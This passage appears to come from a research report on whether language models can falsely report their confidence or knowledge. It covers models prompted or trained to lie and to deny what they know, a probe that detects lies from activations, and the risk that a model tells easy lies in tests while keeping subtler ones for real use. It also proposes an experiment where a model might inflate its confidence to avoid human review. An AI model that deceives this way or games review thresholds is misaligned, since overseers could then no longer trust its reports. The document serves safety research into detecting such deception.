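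Stated belief did change with the role that a prompt gave the model. Under the prompts that requested falsehoods, some of Qwen's answers were not deceptive, for instance because it refused or presented the answer as incorrect. Its mean stated belief in these answers was between 0.06 and 0.57 in the original conversation, depending on the prompt and benchmark, and between 0.47 and 0.94 in a fresh one. The role lowered these ratings, whereas hiding a lie would have meant raising them, but the difference shows that a rating can shift with instructions that do not mention it.

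The models that Cooney and colleagues trained stated what they knew in their reasoning but denied it in their replies, which shows that false self-reports are possible. Such a model would probably also give a false number if asked how likely it was that it knew the user's gender, although the researchers did not ask for numbers. The models were explicitly trained to deny what they knew, so the results are little evidence of how often a model would learn to do this without such training.

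Starting a fresh conversation helps guard against pressure from a prompt, but it would not help with a model that has learned to conceal something in every conversation. Rewarding accurate confidence has a similar limit, because developers can score a model's confidence only on questions whose answers they can check. A model could learn to report its confidence accurately on those questions and still misreport it for claims about its own aims or about events that only it observed.

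Activations might reveal a false report even if the words do not. In the set of prompted lies, half the prompts that led models to lie also told them to keep up the lie if challenged. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, which suggests it could often detect a lie even when the model falsely denied it. Its balanced accuracy fell to 0.65 on the trained models, whose stated answers were also the least trustworthy.

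A capable model could also behave differently when it recognises a test. Cooney and colleagues suggest that it might tell easily detected lies during an evaluation and keep subtler ones for real use. They know of no direct study of this for lie detection. The same problem would apply to confidence reports, since a model could build up a record of honest low ratings in tests and then give a high rating to a false claim that mattered.

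These studies did not give a model a reason to misreport its confidence while leaving it free to tell the truth. An experiment could do so by giving the model the relevant facts in a document in the prompt and telling it that a human will review any answer it rates below a certain confidence level. The experiment would need to compare false claims the model has an incentive to protect with false claims it was merely told to write. If the threat of review raised the model's ratings only for the first kind, the model would be adjusting its stated confidence to protect the deception.
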